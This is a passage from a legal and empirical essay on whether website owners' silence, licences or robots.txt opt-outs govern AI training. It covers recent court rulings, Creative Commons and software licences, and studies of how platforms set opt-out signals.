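No American court appears to have ruled on implied licence as a defence to AI training. Pomerantz wrote in 2025 that the defence had not yet been the subject of major litigation, and AI companies have relied mainly on fair use. They have had many chances to raise implied licence, since ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* counted 139 American suits by 31 August 2026.

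A German court has rejected the nearest equivalent, bare consent. GEMA, a music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced when a user simply asked for the words of a named song. In its judgment of 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, which counted as copying, and then considered whether the rightholders had consented (Gesetze Bayern, 2025).

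OpenAI had to prove that the lyrics were freely accessible. GEMA disputed this, saying it had never licensed them for online use, and most of the websites OpenAI cited carried reservations of rights. The judges did not need to resolve the dispute, because they held that training is not a usual use that rightholders must expect after publishing openly. They thought this was especially clear when a model memorises a work, since OpenAI called such reproduction a "rare bug" and was trying to prevent it. They also distinguished training from the use of thumbnails, because training may produce copies that nobody can trace to the rightholder. They reasoned that a finding of consent would also undermine the text and data mining exception, which lets developers copy works only for analysis.

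The judges cited little evidence about custom. Training was not unusual by 2025, although widespread copying alone would not establish a custom. The reasoning about the mining exception is stronger, but it depends on a European statute that already determines which copying is allowed when a rightholder stays silent, and American law has no such statute.

The ruling is also narrower than its wording suggests. The case concerned lyrics memorised in the models, not the copies OpenAI made to assemble its dataset. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court considered that the exception covers copying to create training data. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a rightholder consents to training that leaves no recognisable copy in the model, although its remark about usual uses was broad enough to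 include such training. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

The same regional court ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, this time against Suno, whose AI model generates music. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report by the German music site laut.de, Suno had acknowledged using "Forever Young", among other material, while developing its model. The judgment, also in Gesetze Bayern (2026), found that Suno had copied six songs in its models, in whole or in part, without GEMA's consent. That decision was not final either. In *Like Company*, a case before the EU's highest court, Advocate General Szpunar has advised against inferring consent from open publication, but his reasoning concerned grounding.

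### Works under open licences

Many works on the web carry a written licence, so a developer need not infer the owner's consent from silence. Whether the owner has consented to training depends on what the licence permits and on what conditions.

CC BY, the most permissive of the main Creative Commons licences, lets anyone copy, share and adapt a work, even commercially, if they give credit. The share-alike version, which Wikipedia uses, also requires anyone who shares an adaptation to offer it under the same or a compatible licence. Other versions forbid commercial use or the sharing of adaptations. An author who chose CC BY in 2008 was probably not thinking of AI, but the licence permits copying for any purpose, and training involves copying. Unlike an ordinary implied licence, CC BY cannot be revoked for anyone who follows its terms.

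CC BY 4.0 requires credit when someone shares the work with the public. A developer that publishes its dataset therefore has to give credit, but one that keeps it private can argue that it has nothing to attribute. Whether releasing a model requires credit depends on whether the model contains the work, and courts disagree about that. Share-alike terms would apply to the model only if it counted as an adaptation of the work, and a model that has merely learned patterns from millions of pages fits that description poorly. The author has a stronger claim if a chatbot outputs a recognisable passage without credit. The non-commercial Creative Commons licences restrict copying as well as sharing, so a company that trains a commercial product cannot rely on them.

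Creative Commons licences do not restrict uses that need no permission. If a copyright exception such as fair use already allows a developer to copy works for training, the developer does not have to follow the licence conditions.

Permissive software licences raise a similar issue. The MIT licence, one of the most common, lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the code, as long as all copies or substantial portions include the copyright notice and the licence text. This condition covers all copies, not only published ones, so it might apply to a private dataset from which the developer has stripped the notices.

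Programmers sued over missing notices in *Doe v. GitHub*. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the world's largest host of open-source code. The AI coding tools Copilot and Codex were trained on billions of lines of public code, including all the public projects on GitHub. The programmers alleged that the tools sometimes reproduced code almost word for word, without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, the trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed most of their claims in May 2023. By the time of the appeal, three claims remained, two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids removing or altering copyright information.

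The Ninth Circuit considered only the claim about copyright information and ruled for the companies on 16 September 2026. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, held that the programmers had not described the removal of information from an existing copy, because by their own account the tools created new works that had never contained it. The court declined to consider the programmers' other theory, which concerned "input" rather than the tools' output, because they had forfeited it. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had filed a brief in the case, Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the ruling a "big win" for internet users and programmers.

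The ruling does not decide whether open-source licences permit training, or whether their attribution terms apply to it. The trial court may have reason to consider the licence terms under the contract claims, which were not part of the appeal. The programmers have no remaining claim for copyright infringement, so the companies do not have to prove a licence as a defence.

Creative Commons has decided that its licences need a supplement. In April 2025 it called for "preference signals", which would let creators and dataset holders help decide whether and how developers use their content for training (Creative Commons, 2025). It recommended a proposal by the social network Bluesky as an example of how a platform might do this for its users. In June 2025 it published a draft of its own, CC signals, which would let the holder of a collection ask developers for credit, a contribution in money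 or in kind, or openness in the resulting AI system.

A signal like this does not change a Creative Commons licence that the author has already granted. It could matter more for a work with no open licence, because a publisher who asks for something in return has not silently agreed to unconditional training. But in the 1927 radio case, the Supreme Court found a licence even though AT&T had reserved the question of payment. A court could likewise find that a publisher who invites developers to train and asks for a contribution has granted a licence and can only claim the money under a contract, unless the signal makes clear that permission depends on the contribution.

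## Whether a site owner's refusal binds a crawler

A publisher that tells AI crawlers to stay away can usually defeat an implied-licence defence, because a developer cannot properly infer consent from a refusal. But to win damages or a court order, the publisher must also show that the crawler's operator broke a law, and American courts have seldom treated ignoring a robots.txt file as unlawful in itself.

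If a newspaper blocks OpenAI's GPTBot in robots.txt and the crawler copies its articles anyway, the newspaper can sue for copyright infringement, and OpenAI cannot claim it had permission. OpenAI can still argue fair use, and if that defense succeeds, the copyright claim fails despite the refusal. A forum's operator often cannot sue for infringement, even though it controls the robots.txt file, because its members usually own the copyright in their posts.

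Site owners have therefore turned to claims based on how a crawler accessed their sites, using laws against circumventing digital locks, laws against hacking, contract law, and trespass.

### A "keep off the grass" sign

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, for instance by decrypting an encrypted film. American courts disagree about whether the copyright owner must also show that the circumvention was connected to infringement. Where courts don't require this, a developer could be liable even if its training was fair use, so the claim attracts publishers.

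Ziff Davis owns Mashable, CNET and more than 40 other online publications, and puts few of its articles behind paywalls. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the company alleged that GPTBot had copied its articles despite instructions in robots.txt, and that the crawler's activity on some of its sites rose after Ziff Davis refused access, according to Courthouse News.

On 15 December 2025, a federal trial judge in New York rejected the claim that ignoring robots.txt circumvents an access control (Stein, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor ordinarily has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets this definition. Stein found that robots.txt does not, because a crawler can fetch a page without doing anything about the file except "impertinently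 disregarding the request". He compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which does not control access to a lawn. He added that even if the file did control access, OpenAI had not circumvented it, because circumvention means disabling or bypassing a control, and OpenAI had at most ignored an instruction.

Ziff Davis relied on a 2007 Pennsylvania decision that treated a robots.txt file as an access control. In that case, the file actually prevented people from viewing old pages of a website through the Wayback Machine, a web archive. The Pennsylvania court also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

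Ziff Davis then proposed a revised complaint with more serious allegations, quoted on Barry Sookman's blog. It alleged that OpenAI had publicly encouraged website owners to use robots.txt against GPTBot, that its employees found that obeying the file hindered their work, and that the company then reconfigured the crawler to ignore it. On 18 December, Stein refused the amendment as futile. The file stops a crawler only if the crawler's creator chooses to obey it, and he held that other operators' compliance does not change that.

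Stein's reading fits the robots.txt standard, which states that its rules are not a form of access authorisation. But the new allegations could matter in a dispute over implied licence. If OpenAI invited publishers to refuse through robots.txt and then ignored their refusals, it could hardly treat other publishers' failure to refuse as permission. Meltwater lost a similar argument partly because it had reserved the right to ignore robots.txt.

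Most of the lawsuit continued. OpenAI had not asked Stein to dismiss the two main claims, which allege infringement through training and through ChatGPT's output. He allowed claims that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement and removed copyright information from articles, along with a trademark claim limited to the Mashable name. In June 2026, OpenAI argued that a recent Supreme Court decision, *Cox v. Sony*, ruled out the claim about users' infringement, according to Law360's *Ziff Davis, Inc. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*.

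The ruling concerns one statute, and few other rulings address robots.txt. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a search of a large legal database found only 17 results mentioning robots.txt or robot exclusion. In Canada, publishers including the *Toronto Star* have made a similar circumvention claim against OpenAI in an Ontario court. Sookman's blog suggests that Canadian judges may consult the American decisions, because Canada's protections for digital locks resemble the American ones.

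### Barriers that admit people and stop machines

A site owner has a better claim if it uses a barrier that stops crawlers, even if anyone can read the page in a browser. Two American judges considered this in July 2026, in cases about SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated access to its search results. Both cases involved SerpApi, a company that sells data from those results.

Reddit (2025) sued three scraping companies, including SerpApi, and Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine. It alleged that the scrapers had bypassed Google's controls to reach almost three billion search results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks, and that Perplexity had used the extracts to ground its answers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026), Perplexity replied that buying scraped data is not circumvention and objected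 to the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and the alleged wrongdoing.

The federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, let the main circumvention claims proceed, for reasons set out in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard could not control access to text that any person could read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens only for residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity had itself circumvented the barrier, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity set the terms of the searches and ran them. On this reasoning, the law can bar machines from a website that any person can read, provided that something more than a notice keeps them out.

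Google had less success with its own lawsuit against SerpApi. The Next Web reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in California, agreed that SerpApi's methods amounted to circumvention. But the statute protects only copyrighted works, and only where the barrier has the copyright owner's authority. On 20 July she permanently dismissed the claims about results that contained no copyrighted material. For copyrighted items in Google's information panels, she thought Google had not plausibly shown that the owners had authorised it to protect them, but she let it try again.

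Google added licensing terms to its complaint against SerpApi in August, according to Southern's *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed what was left of the case on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend its complaint again.

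The two decisions reached different results but can be reconciled. Engelmayer distinguished Google's case because Reddit had described specific terms in its agreement with Google that restricted use of its content and required protection against unauthorised access. Google had at first said little more than that it held licences. Both judges looked for authority from copyright owners, so neither treated a website's wish to exclude scrapers as sufficient.

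Reddit's authority came partly from its user agreement, in which members grant the company rights over their posts. Few members are likely to have thought about Google's defences when they accepted it. The agreement may satisfy the statute, but it is weak evidence that members wanted to exclude AI companies. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticises the case as bad for the open web.

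### Whether a public page has a gate

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against hacking, makes it unlawful to access a computer "without authorization" and lets some victims sue. If a site owner's refusal withdrew authorisation, a company that crawled the site anyway could be liable even for copying facts, which copyright does not protect.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that his improper purpose did not make this a violation of the Act. It described the test as whether the "gates" are up or down, meaning whether a person may enter that part of the computer at all.

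The leading case on scraping is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis of companies' workforces. LinkedIn told it to stop and tried to block it, and hiQ asked a court to prevent the blocking. The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ in 2019, and again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. It reasoned that a page open to everyone has no access restriction to bypass, so LinkedIn's refusal probably did not make hiQ's access unauthorised. Both rulings concerned a preliminary order, so they did not settle whether hiQ had broken the law.

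Robots.txt would be a weak candidate for a gate under this approach. The post on Eric Goldman's blog notes that Stein's comparison with a lawn sign should help scrapers argue this, although Stein was interpreting a different statute. A barrier like SearchGuard, which lets people through and stops machines, is harder to classify. Engelmayer's comparison with a door supports calling it a gate, but the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ even though LinkedIn had tried to block hiQ by technical means.

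As Chang and He note, the Ninth Circuit also mentioned other claims that a scraped website might bring, including breach of contract, copyright infringement and trespass. LinkedIn succeeded on the contract claim in November 2022, when the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The refusal probably had no force under the hacking law, but it was enforceable against a company that had accepted it as a contract.

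### Terms that nobody clicked

Someone who creates an account and clicks "I agree" is normally bound by a website's terms. Most crawler operators never take this step, because a crawler can fetch a public page without an account. In that case, American courts generally ask whether the operator knew about the terms, or had reasonable notice of them, and acted in a way that showed acceptance.

In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used software to search a database of people who had registered web addresses. Each result came with terms restricting its use for marketing, and Verio knew those terms. The Second Circuit held that a company that takes a benefit knowing the conditions attached to it accepts them, even if it never says so.

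This helps a publisher that has written to a developer and quoted its terms. It helps much less if the terms are behind a link at the bottom of a page that no employee of the developer has opened, and not at all if the developer only downloads the articles from Common Crawl.

Accepting a site's terms does not always bar a company from collecting its public pages. Meta sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects web data and had accounts on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2024 a California judge, Edward Chen, held that Meta's terms covered what Bright Data did as a user and did not forbid it to collect public pages while logged out. Another website could write broader terms, but it would still have to show that a logged-out visitor had agreed to them.

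### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even if a site owner proves a contract, the Copyright Act may preempt, or displace, the claim. The Act preempts state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to copyright, but a claim usually survives if it contains an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying.

X, the social network, ran into this rule when it sued Bright Data over scraping. In May 2024 another California judge, William Alsup, dismissed its complaint. X's users own their posts, and X has only a non-exclusive licence to them. Alsup reasoned that if X could use state law to stop others from copying those posts, it would in effect create a private copyright system and could prevent copying that users would welcome or that fair use permits.

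Reddit has tried to avoid this problem in its lawsuit against Anthropic, which it accuses of scraping posts to train the chatbot Claude. It sued in a California state court in 2025, alleging breach of contract and making four other state-law claims. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back in March 2026. She held that Reddit's complaint concerned how and why Anthropic had entered the site, the strain on its servers, broken privacy promises to users, and false statements by Anthropic.

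*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that Reddit's user agreement allows bots but prohibits scraping. Judge Thompson wrote that Anthropic was bound by the agreement, but she was relying on allegations that Anthropic had not yet had to answer, and her order decided only which court would hear the case. Anthropic argued copyright preemption again before a San Francisco judge in August, according to *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (Daily Journal, 2026).

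The decisions on preemption conflict:

| Case | Claims | Did copyright law displace them? |
|---|---|---|
| *X v. Bright Data* (2024) | Contract and other claims about scraping | Yes |
| *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (2025) | Unjust enrichment, meaning an unfair gain at the owner's expense | Yes |
| *Reddit v. Anthropic* (March 2026) | Contract, unjust enrichment, trespass, interference with contracts, unfair competition | No, for the purpose of choosing the court |
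| *Reddit v. SerpApi* (July 2026) | Unjust enrichment and unfair competition | Yes |

The conflict is sharpest over unjust enrichment. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), Thompson thought that Reddit's allegations about bypassed technical safeguards made the claim different from one for copying. Four months later, Engelmayer held that circumvention did not make a similar claim by Reddit different in kind from one for copying.

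Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract, so if Reddit's contract claim succeeds, a website could use its terms to forbid training that copyright law allows. Alsup's objection is strongest against platforms like Reddit and X, which want to control posts that other people wrote. A newspaper enforcing terms on its own articles would own the copyright, but its contract claim would still need an element beyond those of copyright infringement to avoid preemption.

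### Trespass to servers

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), eBay used trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, against a crawler. Bidder's Edge had used software to collect eBay's auction listings, although eBay had refused such visits through robot exclusion headers. The court granted a preliminary order against Bidder's Edge. Its software used only a small part of eBay's server capacity, but the judge reasoned that other companies might do the same and together overload the system. The claim concerned only the unauthorised use of eBay's servers, so it didn't matter what Bidder's Edge did with the listings.

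California's highest court limited such claims three years later in *Intel v. Hamidi*. A former Intel employee had sent thousands of the company's staff emails criticising it. The emails had not damaged Intel's computers or slowed them down. The court held that a trespass claim requires actual or threatened harm to the computer system or to the owner's use of it, and that Intel's objection to the content of the messages was not enough.

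A site owner in California therefore needs evidence that a crawler strained the site's servers or was likely to do so. The owner of a small site that a badly designed crawler knocked offline may have such evidence. But a crawler that collects a whole archive slowly may cause no measurable strain, even if its operator ignored a refusal and trained a model on every article. The claim protects the server that holds the articles, so it doesn't directly address a publisher's objection to training.

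### Chang and He's proposal

Chang and He think that courts could give robots.txt more legal force because the file can form a contract by itself. The website's owner offers access on the terms in the file, and a company accepts by sending a crawler that reads the file and then fetches pages. Each side gets something of value, since the company gets information and the website may get visitors. They cite the Canadian decision *Century 21 v. Rogers* for the point that a company cannot escape a contract by automating its visits.

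Chang and He accept that an owner who disallows all crawlers has made no offer, so no contract can arise where the refusal is clearest. At most, the contract theory helps an owner who admits crawlers on conditions. Even then, the basic robots.txt file has no rule about training, and a judge would have to accept that a company agreed to be bound by a format whose designers described it as voluntary.

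On copyright, Chang and He read *Field v. Google* as establishing that a missing robots.txt file creates an implied licence, and conclude that owners must write prohibitions into the file to avoid granting one. This overstates the decision, which depended on a different signal, the "noarchive" tag, and on what Field admitted knowing. In *Meltwater*, Judge Cote rejected a very similar argument. Chang and He themselves describe a Belgian case, *Copiepresse*, in which the court refused to treat the lack of a robots.txt block as permission for Google News.

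For cases without a contract, they see the file as a "no trespassing" sign that proves the owner did not consent. Because trespass covers only harm to servers, they propose that companies running crawlers also owe website owners a duty of care. An owner could then sue for negligence over damage to its reputation and the resulting financial losses. They give the example of a Bing chatbot that cited a *New York Times* article for the advice that red wine is good for the heart, when the article had said the opposite.

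The example does not quite fit the proposal, because the harm came from an inaccurate answer, which the chatbot could have given even if the newspaper had permitted the crawling. The proposal also leaves out the most common complaint, lost income. Chang and He concede that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, and doubt that a blogger could recover if someone scraped her mathematical proofs and sold them as a book. They also acknowledge that no direct precedent supports the duty, which they derive from an English test.

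A Chinese case suggests a more promising basis. The search company Baidu used robots.txt to exclude a rival, Qihoo, which copied its pages anyway. The court held that the file was a one-sided declaration, not a contract. But Qihoo used robots.txt on its own website, which showed that it recognised the convention, and the court found that ignoring Baidu's file breached commercial ethics. Similar reasoning would fit a developer that publicly tells websites to use robots.txt and then disobeys it. An American publisher would probably have to sue for unfair competition, and Engelmayer's ruling shows how easily copyright law can displace such a claim.

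### Silence as permission, refusal without a remedy

Blake Field lost his copyright claim because the judge treated his silence as permission, which gave Google a defence. If Field had added the tag and Google had ignored it, Google would have lost its implied licence and had to rely on its other defences. Ziff Davis did refuse, but it wanted its refusal to create liability in addition to copyright, and the refusal gave it no claim under the anti-circumvention law. In its claim about training, the refusal can still defeat a defence of implied licence.

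A site owner's refusal achieves little when copyright gives the owner no remedy, either because the copying is fair use, the crawler takes only facts, or the owner does not hold the copyright. The owner may then need a technical barrier, a contract that the developer knowingly accepted, or proof of damage to its servers. This favors large platforms, which can afford barriers and lawyers more easily than a blogger can.

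Judges still have good reasons not to enforce every notice. If any sentence on a website could bind all visitors, owners could use it to forbid criticism or price comparison, and platforms could restrict posts whose authors want them to circulate. But if notices have no force, owners who object have reason to restrict access to their sites. Chang and He warn that such restrictions would break up the open web and reduce the range of material available to both people and machines.

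A narrower solution would make a refusal legally binding if it covers a defined use, takes a recognised form and comes from someone entitled to make it. American judges have little room to create such a rule, but legislators can. The European Union has done so for text and data mining, where an exception allows copying unless the rights holder has validly reserved their rights.

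## Who sets opt-out signals and whether crawlers obey them

A rule that lets publishers refuse AI training works only if publishers state their refusal and the companies running crawlers read it. Most publishers who refuse use robots.txt, whose basic format lets them refuse particular crawlers but not particular uses of their content. Several groups have designed signals that specify uses, but few site owners have adopted them on their own initiative. AI companies differ in whether they obey even robots.txt.

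### Signals that name a use

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) follows European law most closely. A publisher uses a file, a server's response or a page tag to declare that it reserves its rights over text and data mining, and can link to licence terms. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes many of the web's standards, published the final version in May 2024, but according to Lawenda it is not on W3C's track for formal standards. If a publisher doesn't use TDMRep, the EU's mining exception applies unless the rightholder has objected in some other way. In October 2026 Lawenda found TDMRep files containing an opt-out on no more than 173 domains in any of five European countries.

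Cloudflare's Content Signals are in much wider use. A publisher adds a line to robots.txt such as:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

This line permits search indexing and refuses training. The publisher in the example has left out a third signal, "ai-input", which covers grounding. An omitted signal neither grants nor restricts permission, so whether a chatbot company may use the content for grounding depends on what the law and the publisher's other conduct imply.

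The Internet Engineering Task Force's AI Preferences group is drafting a common vocabulary for publishers and developers. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as work in progress and lists how to preserve a preference when data passes from one company to another as a key open question. The group's 2025 drafts treat an unstated preference as neither a yes nor a no, as does Cloudflare.

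Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets a publisher set conditions on the use of its content, as well as allow or refuse it. The publisher links from robots.txt to a file of licence terms, in which it can ask for credit or payment. A group of publishers and technology companies released version 1.0 in December 2025. A publisher without such a file has offered no terms, but this does not mean it offers its work for free.

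The International Press Telecommunications Council, a standards body for news media, recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers in its March 2026 guidance, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. They include plain-language statements, firewall blocks and notices embedded in PDFs. But Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, found across about 4 million domains that robots.txt is still the dominant way to address crawlers and that ai.txt is only emerging, mostly on technology sites.

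*terms.txt* (2026) argues that publishers are using robots.txt as if it were a licensing system, although the file can only state a preference. The paper proposes a protocol that would also handle payment. It cites Cloudflare data in which OpenAI's GPTBot is the AI crawler that the most sites block by name and also the one that the most sites expressly allow.

### Who refuses

Restrictions on AI crawlers spread quickly after chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited the websites behind three collections of training text. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, restrictions grew between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to more than 5% of the tokens in those collections, and to more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites. 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable* reported the 5% figure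 as a share of 14,000 websites, but it is a share of tokens. Lawenda cites the same audit as finding restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text and on 3.4% of sites picked at random.

News publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often than most sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules against 63 AI crawlers and similar programs. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones excluded at least one, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that 467 of 569 startup websites named no AI crawler. Some sites without such rules probably welcome crawlers, since a startup may want chatbots to mention its product and a propagandist may want the widest possible audience. An illustrator's website without them would more likely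 have another explanation.

Liu et al. (2025) surveyed 203 professional visual artists and examined more than 1,100 artists' websites. Close to 80% of the artists had tried to keep their work out of AI training data, according to Patringenaru, writing for the University of California. Demand for a tool like robots.txt was strong, but many artists did not know that it existed, and many who did could not edit the file because a hosting company controlled it. Professional artists have more reason to object than most people who publish online, so the survey is weak evidence about everyone else. But it shows that a group can object strongly and still leave almost no record of it in robots.txt, where developers look.

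Pomerantz would find consent only where an owner knew how to refuse and chose not to. Under this test, an artist who has never heard of robots.txt does not consent by failing to use it to block crawlers.

### Platform defaults in five countries

A hosting company that writes the file also decides its instructions to AI crawlers. Lawenda defined delegated consent as a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users and measured how common it is.

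Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded in the summer of 2026, added Polish domains from older crawls and links, and fetched the sites' settings in October. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. A site counted as opting out if it blocked a known AI crawler from all its pages, used a signal such as "ai-train=no", or refused in words in one of a few standard files. Lawenda left out sites that blocked every crawler, because they had not mentioned AI. Including them would raise the range to between 1.19% and 4.03%.

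Lawenda then compared the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use. Settings that a vendor had switched on by default accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but for only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The vendors' own customers show how much the default matters:

| Vendor | How the opt-out works | Share of its sites that carry it |
|---|---|---|
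| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a Czech shop platform | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% in its three main markets |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off unless the owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off unless the owner selects it | 0.19% |

These vendors have different customers, who may want different things, so the table does not measure what would happen if Squarespace changed its default. But differences in what owners want would have to be enormous to explain a gap this large, and the history of Shoptet's setting also suggests that the vendor's default matters more. Lawenda looked up 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive. On 23 of them, the line refusing training was missing from a copy made in August 2026 but present in one made in September. Twenty-three shopkeepers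 are unlikely to have made the same decision, in the same words, within a few weeks. Lawenda concludes that Shoptet released the line to its shops in a single update. A trial shop opened in November had the line already selected.

Without that one template, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. In Lawenda's statistical models, platforms account for 84% to 90% of the gap between these two countries and Germany. The raw rates are therefore a poor measure of Czech opinion about AI, because they mostly reflect the market share of a company that runs online shops.

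Shoptet's default signal allows search, refuses AI training and leaves AI answers unset. It therefore doesn't refuse chatbot recommendations of a merchant's products, which the merchant may welcome. About 1% of the shops carry a line permitting every use, including training. Because the default refuses training, somebody must have changed the setting on those shops, so their permission is better evidence of a decision than the far more common refusal.

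When platforms set opt-out signals on behalf of merchants, the signals may not reflect the merchants' own choices. A merchant on Shoptet who never opens the settings page appears to refuse AI training, while one who never opens it on a platform that doesn't opt out by default appears not to mind, though neither has made a decision. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default counts as a valid reservation under EU law.

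### Refusals that a crawl cannot see

Lawenda's country figures are biased because they use a list of domains drawn from Common Crawl's records, which leaves out many of the sites that refuse crawlers. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler seldom enters those records.

The Slovak registry publishes every domain registered under .sk, which let Lawenda measure how many opt-outs the Common Crawl list misses. In a random sample of 10,000 of those domains, 7,787 sites responded and 4.30% of them opted out, compared with 2.94% of sites on the list. The list therefore missed about a third of the opt-outs, mainly from sites that blocked CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Opt-outs that did not mention CCBot were about equally common on and off the list.

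The correction also lowers the share of opt-outs from vendor defaults, from 71% on the list to 30% in the registry sample, and raises the share from individually written files, from 22% to 47%. The claim that a platform made most Slovak refusals therefore holds only for the sites visible to Common Crawl. Even the 47% overstates the share of personal decisions, because 43% of the individual files that Lawenda checked across the five countries looked machine-generated.

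The size of the bias is unknown in the other four countries, whose registries do not publish their lists. The Polish list also drew on more sources than the rest, so its rate is not directly comparable. Lawenda formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data. A language model labelled the samples used to check the classification. The checks found almost no false alarms but could not rule out that the classification had missed a fair number of opt-outs. The study covers a single month, and a similar crawl in July would have missed Shoptet's line.

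Counting opt-outs in sites' files misses some refusals, because sites can also block AI crawlers through their network provider. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers on its network, and the block works regardless of what robots.txt contains. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, a marketing firm's post, describes a stronger default for new domains from 15 September 2026, with Cloudflare blocking training crawlers and AI agents on pages with advertising. A developer who read only such a site's robots.txt file might see no objection.

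Written terms, by contrast, add few opt-outs to the total. Lawenda checked linked terms and legal pages on 8,000 sites per country and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of all reachable sites use them to refuse mining or AI training. Terms matter in lawsuits because large publishers and platforms write them, though small sites rarely do.

Many site owners who block AI crawlers by name don't block CCBot, which collects pages for the Common Crawl archive. The share that does ranges from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. AI companies whose crawlers are blocked by the other sites can still get the same text from the archive. Between 20% and 42% of the sites that block AI crawlers by name list only one company's crawlers. Some of these owners may object to OpenAI in particular, but it seems likelier that most of them don't know how text gets from their site to a model.

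### Refusals attached to pictures

The problem is worse for images, because they are often stored on a different server from the page that displays them. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) searched for signs of objection in CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned image links extracted from Common Crawl's archive. They estimated that about 122 million of the English-captioned images carry a copyright notice or claim. Most of these notices were in the image file's metadata, and few images had a notice in more than one place, so a developer who checked only captions would have missed nearly all of them.

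Watermarks were more common, appearing on 106 of the 955 randomly chosen images that Lee and colleagues checked, or about 11%. Software was bad at spotting them. On a measure that combines missed watermarks and false alarms, one detector scored 97 out of 100 on a standard test but only 47 on images from the dataset. This was partly because the detectors mistook ordinary text for watermarks. A developer who wanted to leave out watermarked images could not yet have relied on such a tool.

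None of these marks is a refusal of training. A copyright notice only identifies who claims the work. But the marks make it harder for a developer to argue that it thought the pictures were free to use.

Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the 50 websites that supplied the most images in a smaller English-language sample. Over 60% of the images from those sites came from ones whose terms prohibit scraping. This is another case of delegated consent, because whoever stores the file sets the terms. CommonPool records the address of the image, not the address of the page where it appeared. If an illustrator's picture is stored on Pinterest's servers, a developer following the link encounters Pinterest's terms and robots.txt. If she wrote an objection next to the picture on her own page, the dataset's makers lost it when they extracted the link.

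### Whether training crawlers stay away

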